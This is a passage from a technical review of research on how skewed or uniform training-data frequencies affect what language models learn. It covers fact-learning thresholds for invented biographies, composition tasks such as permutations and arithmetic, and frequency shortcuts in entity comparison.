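Random guessing scores 0.44%, so at r = 0.20 the model had learned almost nothing about anyone. With r held fixed, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. At smaller ratios, the model had to be larger before accuracy rose. Validation loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so the jump doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. Results differed by only about three percentage points across seeds, so chance can explain less of the result than in the Qwen experiment, where copies of one model split into two groups.

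Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended the run at r = 0.20 to 512 billion tokens, by which point the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. Above r = 0.4, the training time needed grew in proportion to 1/r, as it would if each fact required a fixed number of exposures. Below that, it grew much faster as r fell. According to a curve the researchers fitted to the higher ratios, lowering r from 0.4 to 0.3 multiplies the time needed to reach 40% accuracy by about 3.5, compared with 1.33 if growth were proportional. At r = 0.25, the actual time was more than double what the curve predicted.

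### A source that falls below its threshold

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, a fifth of them from biographies. The full set of biographies covered 1.28 million people. They then discarded some people at random and repeated the rest more often, so that biographies still made up a fifth of the data.

| People kept | Exposures per person | Accuracy over all 1.28 million |
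|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | about 50 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | about 80 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | about 89 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | about 100 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | about 200 | 23.5% |

When trained on all the people, the model learned none of them. When trained on only a quarter of them, 320,000 people, it learned nearly everything about that group, since its score of about 25% was close to the most it could get with that many people. Cutting the population by 10%, from 800,000 to 720,000, raised accuracy from 1% to 40%.

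The threshold in the table falls between 80 and 89 exposures per person, but it depends on each person's share of the data rather than on the number of exposures. When Gu and colleagues trained on the full set for four times as long, each person appeared about 200 times and the model still scored near zero, though 200 exposures had been plenty with 320,000 people. (The two runs used different learning-rate schedules, but the researchers found similar trends with both.) The threshold share for one person's biographies is between 0.2/800,000 and 0.2/720,000 of all tokens, or roughly one part in four million. For 1.28 million people to reach that share, biographies would have to make up about a third of the data. In separate runs with the full set, accuracy was near zero at r = 0.3 and about 80% at r = 0.4.

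This differs from the failure in the thousand-item calculation, where a rare item is late but always arrives after enough draws. It could also affect the schedule that starts with a small group, which Zucchet and colleagues tested on biographies alone. If web text makes up most of the data, moving from the small group to the whole population could push everyone below the threshold, and the schedule's benefit might disappear.

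### Limited capacity as the explanation

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. In their theory, a fully trained model stores a limited amount of information, M, and uses it in whatever way reduces the average loss most. Suppose that each fact makes up a fraction p of the biographies. Storing one more bit about the biographies then reduces the average loss by rp. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as A·M^(−γ) above some floor, one more bit about web text reduces the average loss by (1 − r)·γA·M^(−(γ+1)). The biographies are worth storing only if

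$$\frac{r\,p}{1-r} \;>\; \gamma A\, M^{-(\gamma+1)}$$

For small r, the left-hand side is about rp, which is the fact's frequency in the whole mixture. The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is therefore

$$f_{\text{min}} \propto M^{-(\gamma+1)}$$

All the biographies are equally common, so they become worth storing at the same point, and accuracy jumps. Before that point, the model may store none of them even if it has ample room. The answers for 320,000 people amount to about 15 million bits, while a model with 70 million parameters could hold roughly 140 million, at the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in earlier work. In this theory, the model stores information about web text instead because that reduces its loss more per bit.

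To test the power law, the researchers divided 10,000 people into 100 equal groups whose frequencies followed a power law with s = 1.5. Biographies made up 1% of the data. For each model size, they looked for the first group, counting from the most common, on which accuracy fell below 80%. That group's frequency fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152. The theory predicts 1.283, because the loss on web text gave γ = 0.283. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts 14 times rarer, compared with a predicted 19.

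The quantization model leads to the same formula from a different starting point. In this account, the rarest skill that fits in a model has a frequency proportional to M^(−s), where s = γ + 1. A biography is therefore worth learning once it is as common as the rarest web-text skill that fits in the model.

If some people appear in a source more often than others, the number of people a model knows rises gradually with model size instead of jumping, because groups cross the threshold one at a time. With s = 1.5 and the predicted exponent, a model ten times larger would know about seven times as many people. Gu and colleagues likewise expect less visible jumps in mixed sources such as Wikipedia, although each fact would still have its own threshold.

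Other results fit the theory less well. It predicts that storing biographies will raise the loss on web text and that ignoring them will leave it almost unchanged. With 1.28 million people, the loss was 2.668, barely above the 2.667 of a model trained without biographies. With 800,000 people, the loss was 2.688, as high as in the runs where the model learned the biographies, yet accuracy was only 1.2%. Perhaps that model had stored partial information that exact-match scoring misses, but it is hard to tell with one run at each setting.

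Gu and colleagues also found thresholds for calculating the slope of a line and for picking the largest of 30 numbers. Lack of capacity is a less convincing explanation for these, since one short procedure solves every example in each task. The models may have needed more examples, or more time to form the right circuit. The theory describes the best possible use of capacity but not how training reaches it, so it can't distinguish a fact a model will never learn from one it would learn only after an impractically long plateau.

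### Rare facts in natural text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar dependence on frequency in real training data. In models of up to 176 billion parameters, accuracy on a question rose with the number of training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. They report causal as well as correlational evidence for this relationship. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions with little support in the data. Letting a model retrieve relevant documents reduced its dependence on frequency.

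Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities of varying popularity, to look for their threshold in released models. They used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency in the training data. Within the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the popularity above which a model answered 60% of questions correctly generally fell as a power of model size, but the slope varied between families. The relationship is loose, and when the researchers used it to estimate GPT-4's size, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

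More recent work supports the general pattern. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references, and fitted a single S-shaped curve to a combination of model size and how common the topic is. Larger models improved mainly on less common topics, rather than equally on every topic. For 16 models, the curve explained about 60% of the variation. Some of the rest may arise because a subject can be famous while a particular fact about it is rarely mentioned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that models recalled the names of more prominent entities much more easily, but their founding dates only slightly more easily, which suggests that each fact has to be common enough in its own right.

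The gap in recall between common and rare entities now varies widely between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared 200 entities at each of three levels of popularity, measured by the number of Wikidata statements about them. GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the facts about entities in the lowest and middle groups and 47% in the highest. DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose from 35% in the lowest group to 47% in the highest. Llama 4 Scout recalled about 9% in all three groups, which may mean that even most of the popular entities were too obscure for it to have learned much about.

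*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) questions whether missing knowledge is still the main problem for the largest models. It distinguishes facts that a model has encoded in its weights from facts that it can produce when asked directly. The share of facts encoded by frontier models differed by only about five percentage points between the least and most viewed fifths of the paper's Wikipedia pages. The gap in direct recall of encoded facts was far larger. The small gap in encoding is compatible with a threshold that falls as models grow, since even the facts on a little-read Wikipedia page may be common enough for a frontier model to store. But neither the capacity theory nor the count of exposures explains why rarity should still make a fact harder to recall once the model has stored it.

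## Multi-step composition learned from skewed and uniform data

Many questions require a model to combine several pieces of knowledge, not just recall one fact. In *The Power of Power Law*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that models learned four kinds of multi-step problem better from skewed data than from uniform data, even though every test was uniform. In the thousand-item calculation, by contrast, skew lowered the score on a test that weights all items equally. From that result, we would expect a larger penalty when each problem combines several items, since one unknown item is enough to make the answer wrong.

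This goes against the common advice to balance training data so that models get more practice with rare skills. Balancing does help in some cases. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), it nearly removed an early phase in which models favoured the more common of two entities.

### Four tasks with one change

In the arithmetic task, each expression joins five numbers from 1 to 50 with four operations chosen from addition, subtraction and multiplication. Given 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3, the model has to output 2 without writing any intermediate steps. Wang, Dang and colleagues treat a number together with its operation, such as +15 or ×7, as one skill. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters from random weights on about 10 million expressions. The numbers were equally common in one version of the training data and followed a Zipfian distribution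 with s = 1 in the other. They were shuffled before being ranked, so the most common numbers were not necessarily the smallest.

On 100,000 test expressions with uniformly drawn numbers, the model trained on skewed data got about 82% right and the model trained on uniform data about 64%. Both figures are averages over four runs. The skew was fairly mild. The most common number filled 22% of the places and the rarest 0.44%, while in the uniform data each number filled 2%. The models can't have reached either score by memorising whole expressions, because there are about 25 billion possible ones.

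The second task uses the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The model sees four permutations and has to output the single permutation that results from applying them in order. Earlier work had found that transformers fail to learn this from uniform data unless they get worked steps or a curriculum that starts with shorter sequences. A small four-layer transformer trained on 51 million uniform sequences also failed. The same transformer learned the task almost perfectly from Zipfian data with s = 1.5 and the permutations ranked in random order.

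At that exponent, the rarest permutation is about 27 times less common than in uniform data. A run of this length would contain, on average, less than one sequence made only of the 24 rarest permutations. A model that solves such sequences must therefore have learned how permutations combine.

The other two tasks use simple English sentences. In the first, the skills are 20 relations that link each of 20 or 50 invented people to others. The model learns these facts and answers questions that chain three or four relations, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Alice?" In the second, a model with 124 million parameters solves artificial school mathematics problems with two to eight operations, and the skills are the numbers in the problems. Both experiments used s = 1 with a random ranking and three runs per setting. Models learned faster from skewed data in every setting tested,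 including versions of the mathematics problems with and without modular arithmetic.

In the four-operation arithmetic and the permutation task, the skew applies to the parts of a problem. Every problem has the same number of steps, so skew can't help by supplying shorter problems. In the arithmetic experiment of Wang, Yang and colleagues, by contrast, the skew applied to problem length, which made short, easy expressions common.

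### Multiplying hidden signs

To explain the results, Wang, Dang and colleagues analysed a much simpler task. Each of d skills has a hidden sign, +1 or −1. An example lists k skills, drawn independently with probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, and its answer is the product of their signs. If skills 2 and 7 have sign −1 and skill 5 has sign +1, the example (2, 5, 7, 2) has the answer (−1)(+1)(−1)(−1) = −1. The learner sees the skills and the answer, but never the individual signs.

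As in the parity task, knowing only some of the signs in an example does not help the model predict the answer. But when the model knows three of the four signs, the answer reveals the fourth, so common skills can help it learn rare ones.

The learner in this model stores a number w_i as its estimate of the hidden sign w*_i, and predicts the product of its estimates. Training uses gradient descent on the squared error. Two weighted averages determine what happens:

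$$A=\sum_i p_i\,w_i\,w_i^*, \qquad B=\sum_i p_i\,w_i^2$$

A is the overlap between the estimates and the true signs, with common skills counting for more. B measures how large the estimates are. The k skills in an example are drawn independently, so the average of a product is the product of the averages, and for even k the average loss is

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(B^k-2A^k+1\right)$$

Differentiating this gives the average change in each estimate at a learning rate of η:

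$$w_j \;\leftarrow\; w_j+\eta\,k\,p_j\left(A^{k-1}w_j^*-B^{k-1}w_j\right)$$

The first term in the brackets pushes the estimate towards the correct sign, and the second pulls it back towards zero. If A is negative, the first term pushes every estimate towards the wrong sign. This does no harm when k is even, because reversing all the signs leaves every product unchanged.

The push towards the correct sign is proportional to A^(k−1), where A is the overlap and k is the number of skills per example. With four skills per example, reducing the overlap tenfold makes the push a thousand times weaker.

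### How skew strengthens the first steps

At the start the estimates are small random numbers, so some have the right sign and others the wrong one. If their typical size is r, the typical size of the overlap is

$$|A| \approx r\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

With uniform data, the square root equals 1/√d. The contributions of many equally common skills largely cancel, and the overlap shrinks as the number of skills grows. When s is above 1, a few skills dominate the sum, and the overlap stays at a fixed fraction of r however long the tail becomes.

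The formula also shows how much skew changes the first update for different skills. The figures below are multiples of the uniform case, for 120 skills and k = 4, as in the permutation task.

| Skew exponent s | Initial overlap | Push on the most common skill | Push on the rarest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 11 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.6 | about 400 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | about 6,000 | 4.5 |
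| 2 | 7.0 | about 25,000 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 9.2 | about 78,000 | 0.04 |

At s = 1.5, even the rarest skill gets a stronger initial learning signal than it would from uniform data, although the model sees it about 27 times less often, because the larger overlap more than makes up for the lost examples. At s = 3, the overlap is no longer large enough to make up for them.

Uniform data has a second problem in this model. The pull towards zero depends on B, which starts at about r² for any distribution. If the overlap is small enough, the pull is stronger than the push, and the estimates shrink. The gradient vanishes at zero, so a learner near that point learns very slowly and its loss plateaus.

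In this setting, all the skills share the overlap A, so progress on frequent skills speeds up learning of the rest. In the solvable parity model of Nam and colleagues, by contrast, learning one skill does not help the model learn the others.

### Three stages of learning

Wang, Dang and colleagues divide learning from skewed data into three stages. In the first, the model leaves the flat region of the loss around its starting point. They compared training on skewed and uniform permutation data by plotting the loss along the two main directions in which the parameters moved. The slope near the start was much steeper for skewed data. This fits the theory, though a two-dimensional plot can miss other directions in which the loss falls.

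In the second stage, learning the common skills speeds up learning the rare ones. Suppose there are 120 skills, s = 1.5, and the estimates start at a typical size of 0.1. The overlap is then about 0.045. The ten most common skills make up 82% of all draws, so once the learner has learned their signs, the overlap is about 0.82 even if it has learned nothing else. The push on every remaining skill is proportional to the cube of the overlap, so it is now about 6,000 times stronger.

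To look for this effect in the permutation model, the researchers divided the 120 permutations into five groups of 24, from most to least common, and measured the size of the gradient on sequences that contained one permutation from the rarest group. During the second stage, the gradient was much larger when the other three permutations came from the most common group than when they came from the middle groups. This fits the theory, but a large gradient isn't necessarily useful. A more direct test would start a new model with the common permutations already learned and check whether it then learned the rare ones from uniform data.

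In the third stage, the model again learns rare skills more slowly. The overlap is now close to 1 and can hardly grow, so how fast the model improves on a skill depends mainly on how often that skill appears. In the toy model at s = 1.5, the final improvement on the rarest skill is about 27 times slower than with uniform data. In the permutation experiment, the loss also fell more slowly on sequences of rare permutations than on sequences of common ones.

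The invented biographies showed the same trade-off, but there the model had to learn attention patterns that it could use for every person. In the sign task, the learner has no such shared mechanism to learn because it starts with the correct rule for combining skills. Frequent skills help only because they appear in the same examples as rare ones.

### What the theorem covers

The paper also proves bounds on the number of examples needed. For uniform data, the argument starts from two random lists of signs, which agree on about half of the skills. The correlation between their answers is typically about d^(−k/2), so it takes many examples to tell which list is correct. A learner that works by measuring correlations between answers and functions of the input needs roughly

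$$n_{\text{uniform}} \gtrsim d^{k/2}$$

examples, unless it makes an enormous number of measurements. This class of learners includes gradient descent on the squared error with fresh examples at each step. The conversion from measurement precision to number of examples relies on a standard rule of thumb, so the bound is less rigorous for actual training runs than for the idealised learners.

Uniform data contains the necessary information despite the bound. Each example is an equation about k unknown signs. With 10,000 skills and k = 4, a program that solves such equations could use a few tens of thousands of examples, compared with about 100 million under the bound. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) makes a related point about parity, which the right algorithm can reconstruct from a network's gradients on random inputs.

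For skewed data with s above 1 and even k, Wang, Dang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn all the signs from about

$$n_{\text{skewed}} \lesssim d^{2s}$$

examples, for a fixed accuracy and learning rate. One factor of d^s comes from the number of steps needed to learn the rarest skill, whose probability is about d^(−s). The other comes from the number of examples per step needed to keep the gradient accurate. The theorem in the main text asks for a larger batch, which would raise the total to d^(3s), but the version proved in the appendix gives d^(2s). The cost still grows with k, through a constant factor of the form c^k, but k no longer appears in the exponent of d.

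Skewed data therefore has a proven advantage only when k is greater than 4s. At s = 1.5, chaining eight skills takes at least about d⁴ examples with uniform data and at most about d³ with skewed data. With four skills, these bounds are about d² and d³, so the theorem doesn't show that skew helps.

The permutation experiment, with k = 4 and s = 1.5, is outside the theorem's range. So are the arithmetic, relation and school mathematics experiments, which used s = 1, because the theorem requires s > 1. The upper bound may be far too pessimistic, and the bounds for signs don't carry over directly to permutations or numbers, but the theorem still doesn't explain the measured gains. Its main contribution is the mechanism, which also gives skewed data a stronger starting gradient at k = 4.

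The learner in the theorem is also given the fact that the answer is a product, whereas a transformer has to learn how skills combine as well as what each one does. Skew may help with learning how they combine too. In the permutation data at s = 1.5, the most common permutation fills exactly three of the four places in about 16% of sequences. Those sequences show the effect of one other permutation in an almost constant setting, which hardly ever happens in uniform data.

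The proof does not require Zipf's law in particular. Suppose half of all draws go to one skill and the rest are spread evenly over the others. The initial overlap is still large, but the rarest skill now has a probability of about 1/(2d) instead of d^(−s). The same reasoning suggests that training needs about d² examples in total, fewer than for any Zipfian distribution the theorem covers. The results for the celebrity group in the biography experiments are consistent with this.

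### Exponent, order and coarseness

On the permutation task, Wang, Dang and colleagues tried five values of the exponent s with the same starting weights. The model failed to learn within 200,000 steps at s = 0.5 and 0.75, but succeeded at 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Learning began fastest at s = 1.5, but that model fell behind near the end because it saw the least common permutations so rarely. The toy model predicts this trade-off, in which more skew speeds up early learning but slows later learning. The best exponent therefore depends on how long training lasts, as it did for the biographies.

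The threshold between 0.75 and 1 depends on which permutations are common. In this comparison the researchers ranked the permutations in dictionary order, beginning with 12345, 12354 and 12435. When they shuffled the ranking, the model no longer learned at s = 1. At s = 1.5 it learned with the dictionary, reverse and random orders, though slightly more slowly with the random order than with the dictionary order.

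They suggest that the dictionary order helps because it makes easy permutations common, such as the one that leaves everything in place. It may also help by creating a smaller problem within the full one. The 24 most common permutations, which come first in the dictionary, all keep the first object where it is, and so does any sequence of them. They therefore form a complete problem with four objects instead of five. Skew also helped with random and reversed orders, which lack this structure. But the measurements of the three stages used the dictionary order, so the smaller problem may account for part of those results.

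Another experiment made the skew coarser by dividing the 120 permutations into bins. The bins' frequencies followed a power law with s = 1.5, and all permutations within a bin were equally common. The model learned more slowly with fewer bins. With 20 bins or fewer, the loss barely changed in 200,000 steps. With 60 bins of two permutations each, the loss fell by roughly a quarter at most. On the questions about relations, a model trained with four bins also did worse than one trained with the full power law.

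Binning makes the most common permutations less dominant, so some slowing is expected, but the toy model predicts much less than was observed. With 60 bins, the toy model's initial overlap is 3.6 times that of uniform data. For an unbinned distribution at s = 1 it is only 2.6 times, yet the permutation model learned well from that distribution. Wang, Dang and colleagues conjecture that fine differences in frequency themselves help training distinguish skills that would otherwise be interchangeable. If so, the distribution with one common skill and a uniform remainder might work well for signs and badly for permutations. They leave a precise study of this to future work.

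Skew can also be combined with a curriculum. A model trained on sequences of one, two, three and then four permutations eventually learned the task even from uniform data, but with several plateaus. Skewing the permutations as well made the plateaus much shorter, so skew does more than replace a missing curriculum. Language models usually learn composite natural tasks after their components, which would also be compatible with skew helping in this way.

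All the experiments used algorithmic tasks or artificial text, and most trained a model from scratch. None of them tested whether reweighting real text towards a power law would improve reasoning. Natural text is already skewed, and its common skills may not be the ones that appear alongside rare skills in useful examples. The analysis also doesn't rule out that other uneven distributions would work as well or better.

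### Uneven data in other mathematical tasks

Researchers had seen benefits from uneven data before, mostly in parity problems. According to *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019), training failed completely on a parity task when each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, but reached a perfect solution when each bit was 1 with probability 0.6. No single bit correlates with the answer when the bits are balanced, but a slight bias gives every relevant bit some correlation that gradient descent can use. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions*, prove more generally that for a class of functions that depend on a single direction in the input, a small random shift in the average input makes even the hard cases as easy to learn as a linear function.

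These results support the idea that uniform data can be difficult because of its symmetry, but they don't guarantee good performance on a uniform test. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), fully connected networks trained on strongly biased bits reached zero training loss but still made errors on uniform bits. Strings with about as many ones as zeros are typical of uniform data and almost absent from the biased data. Biased training did identify which bits mattered, so it would be more useful as a first phase than as the whole of training.

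Worked steps may change the effect of skew. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) proves that, for a model that learns parity from intermediate steps, a larger difference between the training and test distributions always makes the result worse. Yet skewed training helped in the school mathematics experiment, even though the solutions were written out step by step. The results may differ because each step in the parity task is already easy to learn, so there is no plateau for skewed data to remove, whereas the mathematics model still has to learn many separate number facts.

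*Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) gives an earlier example from arithmetic, in which small transformers learned to find the largest number that divides two numbers, each up to a million. Each model was scored on how many of the possible answers from 1 to 100 it got right. The best model trained on uniformly drawn inputs scored 38. When the probability of a training input n was proportional to 1/n (s = 1), the best model scored 73, although the test inputs were still uniform. With numbers written in base 10, the best score rose from 13 to 48.

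Charton did not shuffle the numbers, so the common inputs were also the small ones. In the skewed data, both inputs were below 100 in 11% of examples, whereas uniform data hardly ever contains such simple problems. The gain could therefore come from easy examples rather than unequal frequencies. The four-operation task controls for this better because its ranking is shuffled.

Less skew in the *answers* also helped. When inputs are uniform, answer k has probability proportional to 1/k², so large answers are rare. In one setting, replacing 5% of the training data with examples whose answers were uniform cut the number of examples needed to learn 27 answers from about 200 million to about 50 million. Giving both the inputs and the answers an exponent of 1 raised the best score to 91. It can therefore help to combine more skew in one part of a problem with less skew in another.

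Flattening the training distribution can also prevent learning. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) studies a calculation from the Collatz sequence, which repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. The calculation depends partly on how many ones are at the end of the input's binary form. Half of all odd inputs end in exactly one 1, a quarter in two, an eighth in three and so on. With numbers written in base 45, the model scored 71.8 when trained on these natural frequencies and zero when trained on either of two flatter distributions. In base 24, it scored about 100 with all three. The natural frequencies fall exponentially, not as a power law, so this is evidence for the value of uneven data in general rather than Zipfian data in particular.

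Some researchers call it *positive distribution shift* when training on a distribution different from the test distribution improves the test result. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) applies the idea to parity and reports that a mixture of answer lengths can help with hard tasks. Skewing the skill distribution is therefore one of several ways to make early training easier.

### Skewed meanings in an evolving language

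De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, studied composition by simulating an artificial language that passes from a tutor to a pupil, who then becomes the next pupil's tutor. Each meaning is a 16-bit string, and so is the signal that expresses it. The first tutor's signals are arbitrary. Every pupil is a new neural network that learns from only 320 pairs of meanings and signals. There are 65,536 possible meanings, so it has to work out the signals for most of them itself.

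A language is compositional in this setting if each bit of the signal consistently stands for one bit of the meaning. Such a language is easier to pass on because a pupil can apply the pattern to meanings it has never seen. With uniform meanings, the simulations produced a stable, fully compositional language within about 20 generations. When whole meanings followed a Zipfian distribution with s = 1, the simulations still produced such a language, but it took about 30 generations.

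The most common meanings were the slowest to become compositional. De Ponte and colleagues explain that a pupil meets these meanings often enough to memorise their signals whole, while a rare meaning survives only if its signal follows the general pattern. They compare this with English, where the common verb "to be" is irregular and the rarer "to research" is regular. The networks trained on Omniglot characters likewise memorised common classes and used a general method for the others.

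By contrast, no stable language emerged when De Ponte and colleagues skewed the individual bits. The most common bit was 1 in half of the meanings, the second most common in a quarter, and the sixteenth in about 3%. Pupils almost never reproduced their tutors' signals exactly, although the few most common bits kept fairly consistent signals.

This result differs from that of the permutation experiment, where skewing the parts of a problem made learning possible. One difference between the experiments is the amount of data. The rarest permutation appeared about 64,000 times in training, whereas a pupil saw the rarest bit take the value 1 only about 10 times. Another difference is that uniform data was already enough to learn the artificial language. A pupil sees the whole signal, so it can match one bit of the meaning to a bit of the signal without knowing the others. In the sign task, the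 learner sees only a product, and uniform data gives it almost no information about any one skill until it knows something about the rest.

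## Comparing countries and people: a case where skew delays learning

In most of the composition experiments, an item's frequency gave no clue to the right answer, because the researchers shuffled the frequency ranking. But large countries appear more often than small ones in natural text, so a model that has to name the larger of two countries can often answer correctly by choosing the one it has seen more. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Yik Siu Chan, Jing Huang and colleagues found that small models use this shortcut before they learn to compare areas. The models learned the comparison sooner when all countries were about equally common in the training data.

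### Why frequency is a tempting clue

A typical question is "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". To answer it properly, a model has to recall both areas and compare them. Brazil covers 8.5 million square kilometres and France about 0.55 million. But France appears more often in the training data of OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training text. It is mentioned about 211 million times and Brazil 67 million times, so a model that picks the more frequently mentioned country would wrongly answer France.

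This pair is an exception. Across 215 countries and territories, the logarithms of frequency and area have a correlation of 0.62. If the two followed a joint normal distribution, guessing that the more frequent country is larger would be right for about 71% of pairs. A model can use this rule before it has learned any country's area.

### Telling three strategies apart

Chan, Huang and colleagues considered three strategies: choosing the more frequent name, choosing by position in the question, and comparing the true values. At regular points in training, they asked the model about every pair in both orders and recorded which name it gave the higher probability. They then fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices, whether or not those choices were correct:

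$$P(\text{model picks the first name}) = \sigma\!\left(w_0 + w_f \log\frac{n_1}{n_2} + w_v \log\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

Here σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), n_1 and n_2 are the number of times the model has seen each name so far, and v_1 and v_2 are the true areas. The constant w_0 measures the model's tendency to pick the first or last name. Every pair appears in both orders, which cancels out any preference for a particular country but leaves this tendency.

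To see how much each strategy matters, the researchers removed one term at a time from the regression and measured how much worse it predicted the model's choices. For example, if the full regression predicts 85% of choices and the version without frequency predicts 70%, frequency has a "drop-one accuracy" of 15 points. They call the strategy with the largest drop dominant at that point in training.

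The raw answers support the position measure. When asked partway through training which of two people was born more recently, the largest OLMo-2 model chose the second person named in both orders for 72.5% of pairs.

The other two measures, frequency and area, are harder to separate because they are correlated. Removing one from the regression may cause only a small drop even if the model uses it, because the other can partly take its place.

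### How much task data the model needs

The controlled experiments trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch, making two passes over a fixed total of 1.1 billion tokens. Most of these tokens were natural text from the OLMo-2 corpus. Models of this size did not learn the comparison from natural text alone, so Chan, Huang and colleagues replaced a small share of it with questions like the one about France and Brazil, each followed by the correct answer. Countries that were common in natural text were also common in these questions.

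| Share of task data | Frequency | Position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | peaks at step 200, fades by 1,000 | dominant to the end | never appears |
| 0.01% | same | dominant to the end | never appears |
| 0.1% | same | dominant for a short time | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | same | no separate phase | within the first 1,000 steps |

Each training step covers about 262,000 tokens, so when task data made up 0.1% of the training data, the correct method appeared after roughly 650 million tokens. The researchers saved a checkpoint only every 200 steps, so the model's reliance on frequency may have peaked before step 200.

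The model therefore needs a critical density of task data, between 0.01% and 0.1% of the mixture. This resembles the mixing-ratio thresholds for invented biographies. But the experiment tested only four widely spaced shares, so it can't show how sharp the threshold is. The runs also lasted only 7,560 steps, so the model with 0.01% might have learned the task later.

A simpler explanation for the failure at 0.01% is the small number of examples. If a comparison takes about 20 tokens, the three nonzero shares contain roughly 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons per pass. There are 23,220 possible pairs of countries, and skewed sampling repeats the common ones, so many of the rarer countries would hardly have appeared in the smallest set.

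With so many comparisons at the higher shares, a model could also memorise the answers. To check this, the researchers repeated the 1% run with a fifth of the pairs left out of the task data. True area came to predict the model's choices about as well on the missing pairs as on the others, so the model had learned something about each country that it could reuse. It may have inferred a ranking from other comparisons rather than learned the areas themselves. The check also doesn't cover the 0.1% mixture used in the next experiments.

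### Making the countries equally common

Chan, Huang and colleagues next varied the frequencies while keeping task data at 0.1%. The natural text and the task sentences could each be Zipfian or roughly uniform, which gave four combinations. They made the natural text roughly uniform by selecting passages so that every country came up about equally often. Even with both sources uniform, the most common country appeared 11 times as often as the least common, compared with 6,800 times when both were Zipfian.

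On questions about a country's area or the size of its economy, models trained on Zipfian natural text relied heavily on frequency early in training, regardless of how the task sentences were distributed. This reliance was much weaker with uniform natural text, and it nearly vanished when the task sentences were uniform too. The correct method appeared earliest and became strongest when both the natural text and the task sentences were uniform, and it was weakest when both were Zipfian.

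A third task, judging which of two people was born more recently, gave a different result. The model's early reliance on frequency was strong when the task sentences were Zipfian and weaker when they were uniform. The researchers suggest that this is because natural text mentions people much less often than countries. The most common person in their Zipfian text appeared 9,598 times, compared with 165,998 for the most common country, so the task sentences made up a larger share of the model's training text about people.

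Even late in training on Zipfian data, the models were still more accurate when the correct country was also the more common one. We would expect this from a leftover shortcut, but it could also arise because the models get more chances to learn that a country is large when it comes up often.

The main result is ambiguous in the same way. Uniform data removes the shortcut, but it also gives the model more practice with rare countries, and the test weights all pairs equally. In the thousand-item calculation, the extra practice alone makes uniform data better on such a test over a long run. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the distribution Zipfian but assigning the frequencies at random, so that common countries were no larger on average than rare ones. If learning were still slow, the shortcut could not be the main cause.

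Selecting passages also changes what the text is about. Chan, Huang and colleagues give the example of leaving out passages about United States politics and including ones about tropical fruit in Madagascar. They did not control for such changes and say there is no straightforward way to do so. The intervention is therefore good evidence that changing the training text changes the order and speed of learning, but weaker evidence that frequency alone is responsible.

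### The same order in larger models

The OLMo-2 models were trained on natural text without added comparisons. Chan, Huang and colleagues applied the same regression to 26 checkpoints from each of four model sizes, using three wordings of every question. For country area, frequency came before position in all four sizes.

| Model | Correct comparison becomes dominant | Accuracy at the last checkpoint |
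|---|---|---|
| 1B | never | 61% |
| 7B | never | 65% |
| 13B | after about 1 trillion tokens | 74% |
| 32B | after about 400 billion tokens | 85% |

The 13B model's final accuracy is only slightly above the 71% that frequency alone might give, so it doesn't by itself show that the model learned to compare areas. The regression is better evidence of that.

Accuracy also fell sharply in some models early in training. The 7B model scored 68% after 17 billion tokens and 53% four billion tokens later. A switch from frequency to position would explain this, because choosing by position scores exactly 50% when the test includes both orders. The reason for the switch is less clear. The researchers suggest that each new strategy is harder to learn but reduces the training loss more than the one before. This explanation makes sense for comparing true values, but not for choosing by position, which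 doesn't help identify the larger country. Models may learn to rely on position from other kinds of sentences, where word order predicts what comes next.

To test whether the pattern held beyond country area, the researchers gave the 32B model nine comparisons, including the populations of states, the founding years of universities and the box-office takings of films. They asked each in two directions, such as which country was larger and which was smaller. At the first checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was dominant in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong, so weak knowledge of the answers does not fully explain the early preference. A new run of the 1B model from its starting weights showed the preference even earlier, within the first 200 steps for seven of the nine tasks.

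Nobody changed the word frequencies for these larger models, so Chan, Huang and colleagues do not claim that skew caused the models' delays. They also limit their conclusions to entity comparison, because other tasks may not have the same shortcuts.

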